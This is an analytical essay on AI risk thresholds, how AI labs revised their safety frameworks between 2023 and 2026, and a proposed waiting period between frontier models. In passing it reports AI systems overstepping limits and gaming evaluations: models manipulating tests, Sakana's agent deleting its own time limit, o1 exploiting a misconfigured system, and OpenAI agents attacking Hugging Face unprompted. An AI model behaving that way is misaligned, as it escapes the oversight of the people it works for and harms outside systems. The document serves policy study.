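The computing power used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure. A developer can calculate it before training begins, without anyone having to agree on what the model can do. Lawmakers count it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Operations | Rule or proposal | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The Future Society's 2023 proposal | Strict rules from this level upwards | Not adopted |
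| 10^23 | US executive order of 2023, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines of 2025 | The model normally counts as general-purpose and needs documentation | In use |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk" and requires testing, security and incident reports | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
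| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023, for other models | Reports on training and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. A limit of 10^23 would therefore cover GPT-3, which was never a plausible threat to humanity. A limit of 10^25 would still cover GPT-4, which failed ARC's replication test, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. This would be a serious objection to a ban at 10^25, but it is a much weaker one to the EU's rule, which mostly requires developers to look for dangers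 and reduce them.

A fixed limit also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with less. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over three years that is 4.5 halvings, so a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need

10^26 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

which is below the EU's limit. Reasoning models weaken the measure further, because they improve when they have longer to work on each problem after training. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the one OpenAI rated High for biology.

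Benchmark scores measure ability more directly and cost little, but in biology developers can no longer rely on poor scores to rule out danger. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, but passing does not show that the risk is high. If the threshold had been matching a top team of virologists, a model would have crossed it in April 2025, years before most experts expected, even though that model gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. A newer problem, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges, is that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

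Uplift trials come closest to measuring danger from misuse, but they are slow, and trials with novices don't measure how much a model helps experts. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial and still found the results ambiguous. Uplift trials also provide little evidence about loss of control, the danger from what a model does without a human user directing it.

Incidents are harder to dismiss than test scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the highest danger rating for hacking. But an incident can trigger action only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Waiting for incidents is tolerable where small accidents usually come before large ones, as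 in hacking, but it's a poor plan for engineered epidemics, because the first successful one could be catastrophic.

A sensible rule could use computing power to decide which developers have to test their models, and quick tests to decide which models need a longer trial. This works only if there is time to run the trial.

### Where to set the level

Suppose that 1 in 20 new models is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. The share of flags that are right is

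45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

or about a third. Most flags are false alarms even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models are so much more common.

The test is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.6%. A 32% chance of serious danger easily justifies another month of testing or a restricted release, but it would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

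The share of flags that are correct depends on where the threshold is set. A stricter test that flagged only 2% of safe models and caught 60% of dangerous ones would be correct in about 61% of its flags, but it would miss 20 of the 50 dangerous models instead of five. A looser test that flagged 30% of safe models and caught 98% of dangerous ones would miss just one, but only about 15% of its flags would be correct. Because missing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one, the looser test may be the better choice when the action it triggers imposes little burden.

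Testing flagged models again can also reduce false alarms. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 81% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, two written virology tests would both leave out laboratory work.

These figures are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with real ones. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers need models known to be dangerous, and no released model has caused a catastrophe. The share of models that are dangerous is also a guess. If it were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20, only about 4% of the models flagged by the original test would be dangerous. People who disagree about how common dangerous models are will therefore disagree about how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous, even if they agree on the test's accuracy.

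### How much lead time to allow

A threshold is supposed to come before the danger, so its authors set it some way below the level they fear. If the ability doubles every d months and the dangerous level is m times the threshold, the lead time is

d × log₂(m)

A fourfold margin covers two doublings of the time horizon. When time horizons doubled every seven months, that margin lasted fourteen months. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, the same margin lasts about seven. Restoring the original fourteen months would require a margin of nearly fifteenfold.

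The calculation holds only if danger depends on the ability being measured, which is often doubtful. It also leaves out the time needed to act. Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year to prepare, so if a developer started planning a similar trial when a model crossed the threshold, the seven months would run out before the first participant began. Safeguards have to be ready in advance for the same reason.

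Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to get the timing right. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is the probable cause. In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a baseline year use 3 times as much computing power and use it 3 times as efficiently, a 9-fold gain. At double the pace, the year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

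If computing power still grew only threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining 27-fold growth, which is 3 × 3 × 3, so they would have to improve three times as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour this would take. Progress depends on both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, tripling the speed of progress without more computing power for experiments takes about 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for other uncertainties and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a company's research could change enormously before a threshold based on the overall pace of progress is met.

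Measured progress also lags behind the work that caused it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed as it prepared to sell shares. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

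Anthropic may have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months earlier. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

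METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. An early-warning threshold should trigger while the risk is still low, because one that triggers only when the danger is already high gives no lead time. Crossing the threshold is therefore not in itself evidence that the current models are catastrophically dangerous.

Anthropic's policy allows for the lag by letting the company act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. This solves the timing problem well, but it replaces a measurement with a forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

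### What happens at the threshold

The "then" in an if-then commitment can be more testing, stronger safeguards, a restricted release or a halt. Companies have mostly weakened their commitments to halt while keeping the other three. The table gives the main versions of the two best-known frameworks.

| Date | Framework | Main change | What was approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | ASL-3 was still a future level |
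| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Release only at Medium or below, develop only at High or below, after safeguards | Models then rated Medium at most |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | More flexible thresholds and safeguards | ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | High models can go on sale with enough safeguards, and persuasion drops out | A High rating in biology, three months later |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
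| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No unilateral promise to pause, with separate advice for the whole industry | The largely undefined ASL-4 and above |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Current version of the policy | The automated research threshold, which Anthropic declared met in November |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, new rewrite announced | Version 2 still the basis for rating Astra in September | A Critical rating for hacking |

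Anthropic's original promise was fairly clear. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the commitment covered both development and deployment. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced it with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, public goals it calls nonbinding, and stricter recommendations it will not promise to follow alone.

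Anthropic had practical reasons for the change. RAND, for example, had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised such protection would have to stop developing models, and if its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

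Critics replied that this was not what the company had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described their commitment as depending on other companies, and that the text read as unconditional. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and raises the question of why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. The criticism is largely fair, because Anthropic dropped the promise before competition had forced it to choose. Anthropic acknowledges in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which it pauses while less careful rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

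Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its framework partly conditional on what its rivals do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of the decision to make tests for political disinformation voluntary. The conditions make the clause less alarming, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

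OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with High capabilities, and during development as well for those with Critical capabilities. Astra was the first model to reach Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The first framework had barred further development of a model that remained Critical after safeguards. By September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model that had reached Critical, with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the framework a few weeks earlier, as its models approached the threshold.

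Companies can have good reasons to revise a rule. They learned a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and some early thresholds were badly designed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons. Anthropic declared the revised research threshold met within months, which it would hardly have done if it had revised the threshold to keep it out of reach. Still, the promises to stop have consistently become weaker as the models that would trigger them got closer. Someone who relied on the 2023 wording would have been badly misled about what the companies would do in 2026.

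Karnofsky's idea did better at getting safeguards built. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, and it had ASL-3 protections working by May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first one, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish something comparable. Anthropic is judging its own policy, so its account of the successes is less credible than its admission of failure. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen, because Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed one.

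The commitments worked where a company could meet them alone without losing much, but they haven't yet stopped a company from doing something it badly wanted to do. For example, Anthropic's plans for the automated research threshold include keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for signs of sabotage, and attempting ambitious security projects. These are worthwhile, but none requires the research to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that when Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented its latest measures as voluntary.

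### Whether anything can serve as an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that no event would convince everyone that dangerous AI was near. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* starts with a psychology experiment in which smoke drifts into a room where students are filling in forms. Students report the smoke 75% of the time when they are alone, but only 10% of the time when they are sitting with two people told to ignore it. Yudkowsky thinks the students are mostly afraid of looking foolish.

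A fire alarm solves that problem. The passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody loses face by walking out. The passage argues that AI would have no equivalent. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

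A capability threshold is meant to supply the missing alarm. People agree beforehand on the signal, so that nobody looks hysterical for responding to it. Anthropic designed its thresholds partly for this purpose and found them too ambiguous to persuade others, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. A threshold that one company controls, tests and can redesign is also unlikely to get everyone else to act.

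Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in September 2024. He recalls that people once thought a machine would have to be intelligent to win at chess or pass for human in conversation, and that they changed their minds each time one succeeded. He thinks people are now changing their minds about what makes an AI dangerous in the same way. Around 2010, people would have been alarmed by an AI that lied to its users, edited its own code to gain power or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had arguably done all of these, and hardly anyone was frightened. He could imagine a future where everyone knows that AIs try to copy themselves across the internet, and treats it as one more problem for the cybersecurity department.

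Alexander's own examples suggest that some of the milestones were poor measures of danger. An "AI scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana removed the time limit on its work. Its coding tool had shown a language model a timeout error and asked for a fix, so the model deleted the limit, though the result sounds like a machine escaping its restrictions. In the other example, OpenAI had asked o1 to break into a protected file during a hacking test. A setup mistake made the file unreachable, and o1 used a badly configured part of the system to get at it. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but noted that it had elements of power seeking. Alexander accepts that neither case should have caused much fear, and that people were right not to panic whenever a simple program did something that sounded impressive.

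The reply is sound but easy to abuse, because after an AI reaches any milestone, someone can find a mundane explanation and declare that the milestone never mattered. People can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make a result serious. For an AI breaking out of a test, they might require that nobody asked it to attack anyone, that the target was a real outside system, and that the operators did not know what was happening. Sakana's program and o1 would not meet that standard. OpenAI's agents met it when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

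The response to that attack only partly fits Alexander's vision. Some experts did treat it as ordinary bad security, but OpenAI paused some of its training and began rewriting its safety rules. Amodei called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave the speed of advance since the summer as one of his two reasons. People can evidently react to events without all agreeing that an alarm has sounded, but they have not agreed on how to respond.

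### Who decides

At both companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision. Those managers are also responsible for the company's revenue. They may still decide well, but their finding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold is less convincing than the same finding from someone with no financial stake in it.

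Outside reviewers can help only as much as the company allows. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic and disclose that material had been redacted. Anthropic said the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but readers can't repeat METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement.

The public learned from an amended share prospectus that Anthropic had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, but nothing comparable enforces a voluntary safety policy. This suggests that legal disclosure duties can bring out information that companies' own frameworks don't.

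Anthropic now concludes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI also wants common standards, and its September 2026 post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared measurements and incident reporting. Common rules would weaken the excuse that being careful only hands the lead to a careless competitor.

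### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes an American law based on several of these ideas. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, not only when they sell it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, though he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

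The newest element is a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment.

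The proposal avoids some of the problems with capability thresholds. Nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins, so ambiguous tests matter less. The wait also stays the same length when progress speeds up, while the time a fourfold margin provides gets shorter. But a fixed wait holds back less and less progress if the pace can't be held down. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90. In 14 days they grow by about 9%, so Anthropic's experiment keeps its researchers only slightly behind the best model they have.

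Most published objections are that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures his own proposal would not provide that much time.

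Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Even these figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If it covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a company might be able to advance in steps too small to count. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, without halting research, would gain only two or three days. These estimates and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same family of models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the basic reason the effect is small is that the older AI model is still available, and that doesn't depend on the modeling details.

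Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, Anthropic's waits would add up to 84 days.

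Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. He believes careful developers can make the risks very small. The fog comparison holds only if they can't, since a driver who could see the edge wouldn't need to stop. Only people who share Amodei's view of how hard the safety problem is, rather than Häggström's, can reasonably prefer a short wait. Estimates of how many days the rule would add won't settle that disagreement.

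The value of a waiting period also depends on what people do during it. Sixty days is enough for outside evaluators to run many tests and read a large number of transcripts, but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. The power to extend the wait therefore matters more than its initial length. An agency that used this power would need grounds for holding one model back longer than another. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is still so weak.
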